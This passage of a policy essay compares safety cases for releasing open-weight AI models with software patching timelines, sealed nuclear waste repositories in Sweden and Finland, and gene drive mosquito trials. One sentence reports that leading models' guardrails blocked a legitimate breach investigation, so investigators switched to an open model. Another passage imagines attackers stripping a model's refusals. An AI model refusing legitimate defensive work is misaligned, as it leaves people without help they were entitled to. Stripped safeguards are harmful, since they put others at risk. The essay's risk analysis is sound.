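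It is unclear from these estimates whether open models have caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. But a lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, leads to January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's index is right, GLM-5.3 was still behind it. These claims can both be true, because a model may be able to build complete exploits without being as good at it as Mythos Preview. Defenders have less time to prepare for the first open model that can build complete exploits than for one that equals Mythos Preview.

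AISI had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer who cites a six-month lead is therefore assuming that the next lead will be about as long.

### How much patching fits into the lead

Whether four or six months is enough depends on how quickly people patch. Suppose that every three months, users fix half of the systems that are still exposed to a set of flaws. The share still exposed after t months is then

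0.5^(t/3).

The three-month rate is illustrative. A real safety case would need patching records for the software in question, and the rates would differ widely between products. The last column of the table assumes that defenders first need two months to find the flaws and write the patches.

| Lead before the open weights arrive | Still exposed if patching starts at once | Still exposed if patching starts after two months |
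|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 63% |
| 6 months | 25% | 40% |
| 7 months | 20% | 31% |
| 10 months | 10% | 16% |

At the same rate, about 90% of systems would still be exposed after the two weeks that Z.AI planned to hold back the weights. Two weeks may be long enough to test a model's safeguards, but it is far too short to patch most systems.

The average rate also hides the systems that people rarely patch. An industry expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap offensive AI to do the most damage to equipment such as networked cameras, door controls and building systems, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom update it. If 80% of systems have a patching half-life of one month and the other 20% have one of a year, 21% of all systems are still exposed after four months and 15% after six. The two extra months make little difference because most of the systems still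 exposed are in the slow group, which makes up more than nine in ten of them by the sixth month.

An attacker can scan the internet for unpatched systems, much as a buyer of DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Attackers can also locate the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. Publishing thousands of patches therefore protects the people who install them but may increase the danger for everyone else.

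One advantage of patching over screening is that a patched flaw normally stays fixed without further effort, however long copies of the model remain in use. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so defenders need to go on finding them at least as fast as attackers do.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

If defenders did not have enough time to prepare, attacks should increase after capable open models appear, and they have. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The centre found that the methods were not new, but that AI had made the attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent.

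The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the centre's account does not separate the effect of open weights from other causes. Some attackers used resold access and might have attacked just as often if nobody had published a model. Those who used open models might otherwise have bought resold access. Other things changed around the same time, including the tools that let models run attacks automatically, and Kimi K3's developer had planned to publish that model's weights at the end of July. In August, before Z.AI's two-week delay ended, Axios had already reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

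Comparing attacks before and after one release can't isolate the effect of open weights, because the comparison can't show which model the attackers used in each case or what they would have done without it.

The centre also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. This suggests that many victims had neglected precautions available long before any of these models existed. A few more months to prepare would probably not have changed that.

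### How open weights help defenders

Defenders can use open models too. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3.

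Open models can be cheaper, which matters for small teams. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that runs an open model itself also keeps its unpatched code private, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. Guardrails that don't distinguish investigators from intruders hinder defenders, who can avoid this problem by using an open model.

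But some of these benefits don't require published weights. Z.AI could offer the OpenVuln service while keeping the model closed. A closed developer could also give verified defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did in a limited way with Project Glasswing. The case for publishing is strongest for defenders these programmes leave out and for work on code too sensitive to send to anyone else. But attackers get the same low prices and privacy, and nobody has measured which side gains more.

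### What remains possible after release

Hugging Face could remove GLM-5.3 from its site, which would deter some casual users, but enough copies exist that somebody could easily upload the model elsewhere. The model's page lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, and it shows about 410,000 downloads in a single month, though one user may account for many of them.

Cloud companies have more influence because the model is large. Its 753 billion weights take up about 377 GB when compressed to half a byte each, which should fit on eight H100s. Renting those costs about $22 an hour at October's price. Many attackers would have to rent, so cloud companies could check customers' identities and close accounts they link to attacks. But a company that rents out bare chips may not know which model a customer is running, and a criminal group can buy its own hardware or use stolen accounts.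 Z.AI has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights and needs less than half the memory.

Export controls work even more slowly. Limits on chip sales can make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next model and for some users to run many copies of GLM-5.3. A US ban on distributing the weights would apply to American hosting sites and companies but not to people abroad who already have them, so defenders who obey the law would lose access first.

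None of these measures can recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Faster patching would reduce the harm most directly. In the first example above, shortening the half-life from three months to one would cut the share of systems still exposed after four months from 40% to 6%. With the half-life still at three months, extending the lead from four months to ten would cut the share to 10%.

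## Nuclear waste repositories after closure

Software patching and DNA screening protect people only while somebody maintains them. Spent reactor fuel has to stay away from people for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any government or company has lasted, so the engineers who plan its disposal need a safety case that doesn't depend on anyone maintaining the repository.

Finland, Sweden, France and several other countries plan to put their most dangerous nuclear waste in geological repositories, networks of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock. The operator places the waste over several decades, then fills and seals the tunnels. Engineers call the time after that the post-closure period, and they write a separate safety case for it.

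### What the safety case may rely on

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), through which mostly wealthy countries cooperate on nuclear policy, describes safety cases for sealed repositories in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013). Future societies may choose to monitor a sealed site, and the NEA does not discourage it. But the safety case must not depend on monitoring, because those societies may lose the interest or ability to continue. It also can't rely on archives, land registers or warning monuments to keep people away for more than a few centuries.

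Protection has to come from barriers that work without power, maintenance or staff. Their main purpose is to contain the waste and isolate it from people. If some escapes, they should slow and reduce the release. The NEA recommends using materials that engineers understand well and barriers that work in different ways, so that one can make up for a weakness in another.

Nobody can test a repository for 100,000 years, so the developer writes scenarios, which are simplified accounts of how the site might change, such as an ice sheet covering it or a container failing early. For each scenario, models estimate how water reaches the waste, how much of the waste dissolves, how fast the dissolved waste travels and what radiation dose someone at the surface would receive. The NEA treats these doses as indicators of how good the repository is. They don't predict anyone's health, since no one knows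 where people will live or what they will eat.

Natural sites provide some evidence on the timescales relevant to a repository. Uranium deposits have stayed in place for very long periods, and the inner salt of the Gorleben dome in Germany has had no contact with outside water for more than 200 million years. These natural analogues never match a repository exactly, but they can reveal processes too slow to observe in a laboratory experiment.

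A good deal of uncertainty remains, and NEA lists five ways to deal with it:

1. Show that it makes no difference to safety.
2. Calculate the result for a range of values.
3. Assume something worse than is likely.
4. Rule the event out because it is very improbable or would do very little harm.
5. Agree on a fixed, simplified assumption, which specialists call a stylised one.

The developer also has to disclose unfavourable evidence and say how it will handle open questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2012) describes the safety case as the main basis for licensing and for discussion with interested parties. Discussion with interested parties requires more openness than OpenAI showed with gpt-oss, when it withheld its thresholds for High capability in biology from its outside reviewers.

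### Copper, clay and rock at Forsmark

In 2011 SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, applied to build a repository at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011) is the main report of its safety assessment, SR-Site. SKB plans to bury about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel in roughly 6,000 canisters, about 470 metres underground.

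Each canister has a copper shell 5 cm thick, which resists corrosion, around a cast-iron insert that bears the load. Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, surrounds the canister. Water barely flows through the clay, so corrosive substances move through it slowly, by diffusion. The surrounding rock formed almost 1.9 billion years ago. Its water-carrying fractures are on average more than 100 metres apart at repository depth, and in SKB's model about 5,000 of the 6,000 canister positions touch none of them.

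SKB turned these general jobs into conditions that it could measure or calculate. The table gives some of them.

| Barrier | What it has to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Canister | Keep water away from the fuel | Some copper is left everywhere |
| Canister | Withstand pressure from all sides | Pressure below 45 megapascals (about 450 times that of the air) |
| Clay | Stop water from flowing | Hydraulic conductivity below 10⁻¹² metres per second |
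| Clay | Keep its chemical properties | Temperature below 100°C |
| Rock | Not shear the canister | Movement across the hole of less than 5 cm |

For each condition, SKB's staff asked what could break it during the next million years, and if they couldn't rule that out, they calculated the consequences.

### The calculated risk over a million years

Under the rules SKB applied, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) limits the risk of cancer or hereditary harm to one in a million per year, for a representative person in the most exposed group. This corresponds to a dose of about 14 microsieverts a year, around 1% of natural background radiation in Sweden. The conversion assumes roughly a 7% chance of harm per sievert:

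0.000014 sieverts × 0.07 per sievert ≈ 0.000001.

SSM's risk limit is ten times stricter than the risk constraint that NEA quotes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. SSM wants a detailed risk analysis for the first 1,000 years and a quantitative one up to about 100,000 years. After that, according to its guidance, a strict comparison with the limit is no longer meaningful, and the calculated risk becomes one indicator among several. The assessment still runs to a million years.

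SKB assumed that the last glacial cycle, which took 120,000 years, would repeat for the full million years. It also ran a version with global warming. It identified three ways a canister could fail.

Pressure was the least worrying threat to the canister. In the reference climate, the groundwater under an ice sheet presses on the canister with less than 26 megapascals and the swollen clay adds less than 15, so the total stays below 41. SKB also ruled out failure from pressure in the most severe glaciation it considered.

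Corrosion is harder to exclude. If the clay stays in place, the copper loses at most a few millimetres in a million years. But very dilute groundwater, such as meltwater from an ice sheet, could wash the clay out of about 1% of the holes, those where water flows fastest. Sulphide in the water would then reach the copper much more quickly. On average, up to about one of the 6,000 canisters would fail this way within a million years. In SKB's most pessimistic calculations, the first canister fails after about 50,000 years. To get through the 5 cm of copper by then, corrosion would have to remove a millimetre every thousand years, hundreds of times faster than with the clay in place.

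Earthquakes could also break a canister by shifting the rock across its hole. SKB put the chance of one such failure at 8% over the million years and at about 1 in 40,000 over the first thousand years.

After a failure, the fuel dissolves slowly and groundwater carries some of it to the surface. SKB assumed that people would live at the most contaminated spot, eat only food grown there and get half their drinking water from a contaminated well. Even so, the calculated risk stays below the limit.

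| Cause of failure | Risk up to 100,000 years | Risk up to a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | About 1/100 of the limit | About 1/10 of the limit |
| Earthquakes | Less than 1/100 | Less than 1/10 |

These figures are averages over many simulated futures, and such averages can mislead. Suppose a leak is certain to give people 100 microsieverts a year, seven times the limit, for 10,000 years, but could start at any point in the million years. The average dose in any year is then only about 1 microsievert. Specialists call this risk dilution. SKB checked for it and concluded that the repository still met the limit.

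The failures that SKB could not rule out tend to damage several barriers at once. Fast-flowing water in a fracture washes away the clay, brings sulphide to the copper and carries off the leaking material. For the few canisters that fail, the clay and rock therefore hold back little, and the main remaining protection is that the fuel dissolves slowly. DNA screening and a novice's lack of laboratory skill can fail together in the same way.

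SKB also calculated what would happen if it were completely wrong about a barrier. If all 6,000 canisters had a large hole from the first day, the dose after a million years would be about three times the limit, or about 3% of natural background. The dose would be higher earlier on. A developer of an open-weight model could do a similar exercise by assuming that the refusals are gone, then that an attacker has restored the filtered knowledge, then that DNA suppliers don't screen. There would probably be few barriers to remove, but the exercise would show readers which one the safety case depended on.

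### The dispute over copper

Nearly all of this depends on copper lasting in water that contains no oxygen. According to standard chemistry, pure copper hardly reacts with such water, so it should last. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported experiments in which copper reacted with oxygen-free water and produced hydrogen. Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and others published further results from 2007 on. Other researchers failed to reproduce the effect or explained the hydrogen in other ways.

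SKB judged the scientific basis for the reaction to be weak. It also calculated that the reaction, if it did occur, would add negligibly to total corrosion. This approach is sensible because the safety case then doesn't depend on chemists agreeing about whether the reaction occurs. But the calculation depends on how the reaction would behave underground, and it covers only one way the copper might fail.

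SSM and the Land and Environment Court examined the application in parallel. At the government's request, NEA had also organised a review by ten international specialists with no conflict of interest with SKB. In January 2018 the court advised the government not to permit the repository unless SKB could show that the canister would remain safe in the long term. It listed five uncertainties: the disputed reaction with oxygen-free water, pitting, cracking under stress, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on the last three. SSM recommended approval on the same day.

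Much of the disagreement was about when SKB had to settle these questions. The court wanted the evidence before the government gave permission. SSM thought SKB had shown it could meet the requirements, and that the remaining questions could wait for later licensing steps. SKB submitted more research in 2019, SSM kept to its view, and the government approved the repository on 27 January 2022.

SSM's position is reasonable for a repository, because SKB will spend decades building and filling it, and can change the canister or stop if new evidence turns up. A developer about to publish a model's weights has no later stage at which to act on new evidence, so the court's standard seems to fit better. Under that standard, if an open question could overturn the argument, the developer has to answer it before the release.

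### Forsmark and Onkalo in late 2026

Work at Forsmark began in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). The environmental court had granted its permit in October 2024. SKB still needs SSM to approve updated safety reports before trial operation and again before routine operation.

Finland is further ahead. On 22 October 2026 its government licensed Onkalo, a repository on the island of Olkiluoto that uses the same general design. Onkalo is the world's first spent fuel repository to get an operating licence, which came 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The operator, Posiva, may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters.

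Disposal at Posiva's used fuel repository in Finland has not begun. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) explains that the Finnish regulator, STUK, must first carry out an inspection, and that Posiva has given no detailed schedule. Joule Post expects a start in the first half of 2027. Posiva must send STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years. It plans to place canisters until the 2120s, then fill and close the tunnels. The Finnish state will then take over responsibility for the fuel.

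STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the Onkalo project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). For gpt-oss, OpenAI considered only outside recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. No AI developer could wait 20 years for a review, because the model would be obsolete long before then. But much of the work at Onkalo went into methods and evidence that later projects can reuse, and AI developers could share such work too.

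### People who dig into the site

Rock and copper follow known physical laws, but nobody knows what people will be doing at Forsmark in 3,000 years. They may have forgotten the repository and could drill into it while looking for water or minerals.

US rules limit how long a safety case may count on guards and fences. The Environmental Protection Agency's disposal standard applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons work. The standard requires the operator to keep active control of the site for as long as is practicable, but the safety assessment may count on that control for only 100 years after disposal. The assessment can give some credit to markers and records for making intrusion less likely over a longer period, but it may never assume that they prevent it altogether.

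A safety case must still make assumptions about the people who do dig. NEA sees no way to find out about them: "No amount of modelling or testing is going to provide such information." Regulators therefore prescribe a stylised scenario. For the repository once planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US rules describe a single crew looking for groundwater. They drill with present-day methods through a corroded waste container and into the aquifer below, and don't seal the hole carefully. The developer must calculate the resulting dose, but nobody claims the scenario is a forecast.

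SKB used a similar case at Forsmark, in which a drilling crew accidentally hits a canister and brings some of the fuel to the surface. The crew could face quite high dose rates if they drilled early, but after about 5,000 years the rate would be below background radiation. Someone who used the borehole as a well 300 years after closure would also get a dose below background. A family that farmed the contaminated soil would get a very high dose, although SKB made several pessimistic assumptions in calculating it.

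SSM's guidance excludes intrusion from the total risk, so the farming case does not count against the limit. Including it would require a probability that nobody can estimate. SKB must instead report the result separately, where readers can see it. The better protection is to make intrusion less likely by digging deep and choosing rock with nothing worth mining. SKB found no potential for metal ores in the part of Forsmark it chose.

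A regulator could prescribe a stylised attacker for open-weight models in the same way, with a fixed budget, skill level and amount of data. This would stop developers from choosing their own attacker, as OpenAI did, and let outsiders compare results across models. The regulator would also be acknowledging that no one can predict what people will do with a model in ten years.

Two features of the nuclear scenarios would not transfer well to open-weight models. First, they assume present-day technology. That matters little for drilling, but an attacker's chips and training methods keep improving, so an AI scenario would need a second attacker from several years later. Second, the nuclear rules concern people who dig by mistake. SKB leaves out deliberate intrusion, and a society that knowingly opens a repository arguably takes responsibility for what follows. An open-weight safety case can't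 leave out deliberate misuse, because that is its main subject.

### Keeping the waste within reach

A repository becomes hard to undo only once it is closed. The NEA recommends building it in steps, with an updated safety case at each decision. If the case fails before closure, the operator can do more research, change the design or remove canisters. The IAEA's *Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* notes that several countries are considering designs that would make this easier.

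A 2006 French act requires the country's planned deep repository, Cigéo, to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 act defined reversibility as the ability of later generations either to continue with the next stage or to reconsider earlier choices and choose a different solution. Operation must start with a pilot phase, the operator must be able to retrieve the waste during the reversible period, and only a new act of parliament can authorise final closure.

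Keeping a repository open lets people learn more before they commit to closing it, but someone has to come back and finish the job. SKB examined what would happen if people abandoned the Forsmark repository without completely filling and sealing it. The canisters would survive the first temperate period, but some could corrode through in the glacial period that follows, which in SKB's reference climate lasts until about 66,000 years from now. The calculated dose would then exceed the regulatory limit. SKB calls this a simplified illustration with large uncertainties, but it means that keeping a repository open is not automatically the cautious choice, and that a society likely to collapse or lose interest should close it sooner.

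Unreleased weights also need continuing protection from theft. But an unreleased model doesn't deteriorate like a half-sealed tunnel, and its developer can delete it, so the case for delay is stronger for weights than for waste, at least where safety is the only concern.

Staged release, which DeepSeek's policy allows and Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, is the nearest equivalent to staged closure. The last step, publishing the weights, is much more abrupt than at Onkalo, where about a century will pass between the first canister and the final seal. It is also harder to reverse, since people with enough money and determination could still dig up a sealed canister.

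### How far the comparison goes

Safety cases for open-weight models could also limit how long developers may count on controls that operate after release. The 100 years allowed under the American repository rule would be far too long for AI, but a shorter limit could work. Suppose a developer relies on DNA synthesis screening under the US policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. A reviewer might accept the screening as a safeguard until the policy's next review is due, then ask for a safety case that doesn't rely on it. The developer could not make that case for a model that would be dangerous without screening.

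A safety case for weights may have to hold for decades, while SKB's has to hold for a million years. But SKB's task is easier in one respect, because its hazard shrinks over time. After about 100,000 years, spent fuel is roughly as toxic as the uranium ore it was made from, so the waste needs less protection as the barriers age. A model's weights don't decay, and whether newer models make them irrelevant depends on other developers.

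Groundwater also doesn't seek out the weakest canister, so SKB can estimate how many of its 6,000 holes intersect a bad fracture and work with averages. Attackers choose their route, as a buyer of DNA can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so averages are a poor guide to what they will do. A safety case for published weights has to start from the weakest point, as if SKB had to assume that water always reaches the worst hole.

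When one hole in a repository of 6,000 canisters fails, the damage is limited to one canister, and the others are no more likely to leak than before. Open-weight models differ because once one team breaks a model's safeguards, anyone can download the broken version.

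## Gene drive mosquitoes and releases that spread

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an organism's offspring, so a small release can carry it through a wild population. Unlike nuclear waste, which a repository is meant to keep in place, a gene drive is useful only if it spreads. The most advanced projects target the mosquitoes that transmit malaria in Africa. According to *Gene drive approaches for public health* (2026), a brief from Gene Drive Network, which supports the research, nobody has released a gene drive into the environment, and a proposal for a field trial is at least five years away.

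Like publishers of model weights, developers of gene drive mosquitoes have to make their safety argument before release, because the drive will keep spreading without them afterwards.

### How a homing drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes one, at random, to each of its offspring, so an ordinary gene on only one chromosome reaches half of them. A homing drive reaches more than half by copying itself onto the other chromosome. It encodes Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to a specific sequence. If a mosquito has the drive on only one chromosome, the enzyme cuts the matching spot on the other chromosome in the cells that make eggs or sperm. The cell then repairs the cut using the first chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across.

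Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the target gene in the population. Let c be the conversion rate, the share of ordinary copies in carriers that the drive replaces. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share q² of them have two drive copies and always pass the drive on. A share 2q(1 − q) have one copy and pass it on with probability (1 + c)/2. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

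q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + cq(1 − q).

This assumes that mosquitoes carrying the drive survive and breed as well as others. The table starts from a frequency of 1% and uses c = 0.95. In the last column, carriers leave 25% fewer offspring, whether they have one copy or two.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive without a cost | Drive with a 25% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 3% |
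| 6 | 1% | 42% | 10% |
| 9 | 1% | 98% | 30% |
| 12 | 1% | Nearly 100% | 79% |

Carriers' reduced fitness slows the drive but does not stop it, and the drive reaches 99% by generation 14. While a drive is rare, it grows by a factor of (1 + c)(1 − s) per generation, where s is the fraction by which it reduces carriers' fitness. With c = 0.95, it spreads as long as s is below about 49%. A gene drive can therefore spread through a population while harming it, which is how researchers hope to reduce the number of mosquitoes.

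Resistance is a bigger obstacle. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, and the altered sequence no longer matches the guide. If the altered gene still works, a mosquito carrying it is fertile and immune to the drive, a large advantage in a population that the drive is sterilising. An early drive against a female fertility gene failed in this way. It spread as predicted for four generations but was becoming less common from generation 8, according to a report on the *Second WIN International Conference*, a 2018 meeting on mosquito control.

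### Two experiments with caged mosquitoes

Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) got around resistance by targeting a sequence that a mosquito can hardly change without becoming infertile. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* describes a drive aimed at the part of the gene *doublesex* that *Anopheles gambiae*, a major malaria mosquito, needs for female development. Males with the drive are normal. Females with two copies have a mixture of male and female features, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Males with one copy passed the drive to 95.9% of their offspring and females with one copy to 99.4%, which corresponds to conversion rates of about 92% and 99%.

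The researchers set up two cages, each with 300 ordinary females, 150 ordinary males and 150 males with one copy of the drive, which gave the drive a starting allele frequency of 12.5%. They picked 650 eggs at random to start each new generation. After three generations, about 69% of the mosquitoes in both cages carried the drive. In one cage, every mosquito had it by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share stayed at 65 to 70% for several generations, then reached 100% in generation 11, and the population died out in generation 12. The two cages started the same, so the difference was presumably due to chance.

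The drive was designed not to harm females with one copy, but they produced only about half as many larvae as ordinary females. Those that had inherited the drive from their father produced 22% as many. Males lost no fertility, so the average loss among carriers was about a quarter, well below the level that would stop the drive.

Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in cages about 300 times larger. These had an artificial sunset, resting places and an area for swarming, and mosquitoes of different ages lived together. Two cages started with the drive at 12.5%, two started at 25%, and two had no drive. All four populations with the drive died out 245 to 311 days after it was introduced, while the two without it kept breeding. The researchers estimated that daughters of drive-carrying fathers laid 65%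 fewer eggs than ordinary females (95% interval 43% to 83%).

In these cages, egg production fell clearly only after the drive's frequency had passed 90%. Anyone monitoring a release by counting mosquitoes would therefore notice little until almost all of them carried the drive. Genetic tests would detect it much earlier, if done in the right places.

Neither study found a resistant version of the gene that still worked, but a cage is a small sample. If one mosquito in a million produced such a version, a cage that went through 12 generations of 650 mosquitoes would have less than a 1% chance of containing one, while ten million wild mosquitoes would produce about ten. Kyrou and colleagues also looked at the target sequence in 765 wild mosquitoes from eight African countries and found a single rare variant, which the enzyme could still cut. They still say they cannot call the drive resistance-proof,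 and that carriers may do worse outdoors, where they face predators and compete for food.

### From protection goals to pathways to harm

A drive that works could still do damage. Assessors usually start with what people want to protect and then work out how the release might harm it. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to the *doublesex* drive in West Africa. It considers a hypothetical programme that releases 5,000 carrier males a year for six years in 1% of the settlements in an area of a million square kilometres.

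Earlier workshops in Africa had identified biodiversity, water quality, human health and animal health as the protection goals. For these goals, Connolly and colleagues listed eight kinds of harm and 46 pathways, which are chains of events that would have to happen for a harm to occur. Twenty concern human health and 16 concern animal health. More than half of the 46 involve increased disease transmission, for example because modified mosquitoes bite more often or another species takes their place.

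One pathway concerns malaria coming back after an initial success:

1. The drive reduces the number of mosquitoes.
2. People catch malaria less often and lose some of their immunity.
3. Transmission rises again, for instance because resistance to the drive has spread.
4. More people fall ill than before the release.

For each critical link in a pathway, the assessors write a risk hypothesis, a testable statement that the link will cause no more harm than existing activities do, and decide what evidence could test it. Here, cage experiments and models provide evidence about the first link, and studies of places where conventional control has lapsed could provide evidence about the second and fourth. Testing the third requires a search for resistance on a far larger scale than the cages allowed. If unequivocal evidence shows that one essential link will not occur, the assessors can treat the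 whole pathway as negligible. Otherwise, they have to weigh several kinds of evidence together.

The risks also depend on how well the drive works. A more successful drive reduces exposure in most of the pathways, because fewer modified mosquitoes are left to bite anyone, but it increases exposure in eight, including the one above. The assessment therefore has to cover both weak and strong drives.

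Connolly and colleagues take their standard from an earlier proposal by James and colleagues, under which a drive ready for field testing should do no more harm to health than unmodified mosquitoes of the same kind, and "no more harm to the ecosystem than other conventional vector control interventions". This comparison makes sense because, without a drive, bed nets and insecticides would still be used to reduce mosquito numbers. However, a health ministry that finds a problem with an insecticide can stop spraying, while it may not be able to stop a drive after release. The comparison therefore needs to include how long the harm would last, since two interventions that do equal harm each year can still differ in risk.

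It is also hard to show that a list of pathways is complete. *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission* reports that participants in four African consultations, held between 2016 and 2018, identified much the same goals and pathways as an earlier workshop in Virginia. This is mildly reassuring, although people who follow the same method may overlook the same things. The pathway study also came partly from the developers, since one of its authors, Austin Burt, leads Target Malaria, the research consortium developing gene drives of this kind.

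The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not yet support releasing gene drive organisms, but that laboratory research and carefully controlled field trials could go ahead. They called for ecological risk assessment, phased testing and public engagement. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) decided in 2020 that its existing guidelines for assessing modified insects were a sound basis but needed additions for gene drives. The World Health Organization (WHO) updated its guidance on testing modified mosquitoes in 2021. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling and movement of living modified organisms, has 173 states and the EU as parties, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. The protocol's guidance on gene drives is voluntary and recommends assessing each case separately.

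A safety assessment of this kind leaves out some questions, such as whether the people affected have agreed to the release, which cage experiments can't answer. *Recommendations for environmental risk assessment of gene drive applications*, a follow-up to the pathway study, notes that some concerns about gene drives fall outside biosafety and probably belong in other assessments.

### Where phased testing breaks down

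WHO recommends testing modified mosquitoes in phases. *Detecting the population dynamics of an autosomal sex ratio distorter transgene* describes the first phase as work in indoor cages and the second as field trials with physical or ecological confinement. Larger open releases come later. The developer learns from each phase, and the regulator can refuse the next one.

This works for a mosquito whose modification dies out. With a self-spreading drive, the size of the trial has little effect on how far the drive eventually spreads. In the simple model above, a release a thousand times smaller reaches the same frequency only about ten generations later. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* (North, Burt and Godfray, 2020) simulated the *doublesex* drive across a million square kilometres of West Africa. Simulated releases in 1% of settlements produced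 results ranging from near-complete suppression to a lasting mixture of modified and ordinary mosquitoes, depending on the seasons and on how well settlements were connected.

A very small trial might fail by chance, since a few carriers can all die before they breed. But a trial large enough to show that the drive spreads is also large enough to start it spreading. A regulator would therefore need the same evidence before the first open-air trial as before a full release.

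Running a gene drive trial on an island might keep the drive from spreading further. The University of California Malaria Initiative has studied the mosquitoes of São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off Central Africa, to help design future trials. Isolation lowers the chance of escape, but *Anopheles stephensi*, a malaria mosquito from Asia, has recently invaded Africa, so the sea isn't a reliable barrier. An island population may also differ from mainland ones, which would make a good result weaker evidence of what the drive would do elsewhere.

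Developers can also start by releasing modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. These releases test how well the insects survive and how far they fly, and they give regulators practice. But they cannot test the drive's spread, which distinguishes the final release from the earlier ones.

### Drives that fade and drives that reverse

Self-limiting designs would restore some of the control that phased testing needs. One such design separates the guide from the cutting enzyme. The guide can copy itself only in mosquitoes that also have the enzyme, and the gene for the enzyme is inherited in the ordinary way. If carriers of that gene leave 10% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, its frequency halves about every seven generations, and the drive gradually stops spreading unless someone releases more carriers.

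The Alphey Lab at the University of York is developing "local" drives of this general type for *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, and hopes to have a prototype ready for possible field tests within ten years. Smidler, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *A confinable female-lethal population suppression system in the malaria vector, Anopheles gambiae*, built a two-part system that disrupts a gene essential to females. Such designs require a programme to breed and release more mosquitoes, and to keep doing so, which removes much of the appeal of a drive for poor or remote areas. But a country that changes its mind can stop the releases, and mosquitoes from the surrounding area can move back in.

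Other proposals address drives that have already been released. A second drive could cut out the first and replace it, or could alter the target sequence in mosquitoes that the first has not reached. Another option is an anti-drive, which makes a protein that blocks the cutting enzyme. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions*, a 2024 study, tested an anti-drive against the *doublesex* drive in mosquito populations of mixed ages and found that it inhibited the drive's spread. The study proposes including such tools in plans to reduce risk after a release.

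An anti-drive can stop a drive from spreading further, but it does not restore what was there before. The blocked drive can remain in mosquitoes that already have it, and the anti-drive adds another modification that needs its own risk assessment. A replacement drive would leave its own genetic material behind. Neither could bring back a local population that had died out, remove a species that had taken its place or restore the immunity people had lost. The anti-drive also has to reach places while the drive is still spreading there. The cage results support treating it as an emergency brake that is useful to have ready before a release, but a safety case should not count a release as reversible because an anti-drive exists.

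### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria's experience in Burkina Faso shows how much the early phases can settle. The consortium formed in 2012, with core funding from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, and worked with the Research Institute in Health Sciences (IRSS) in Bobo-Dioulasso. An early Scientific American article, *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village*, suggested the first gene drive release there might be six years away.

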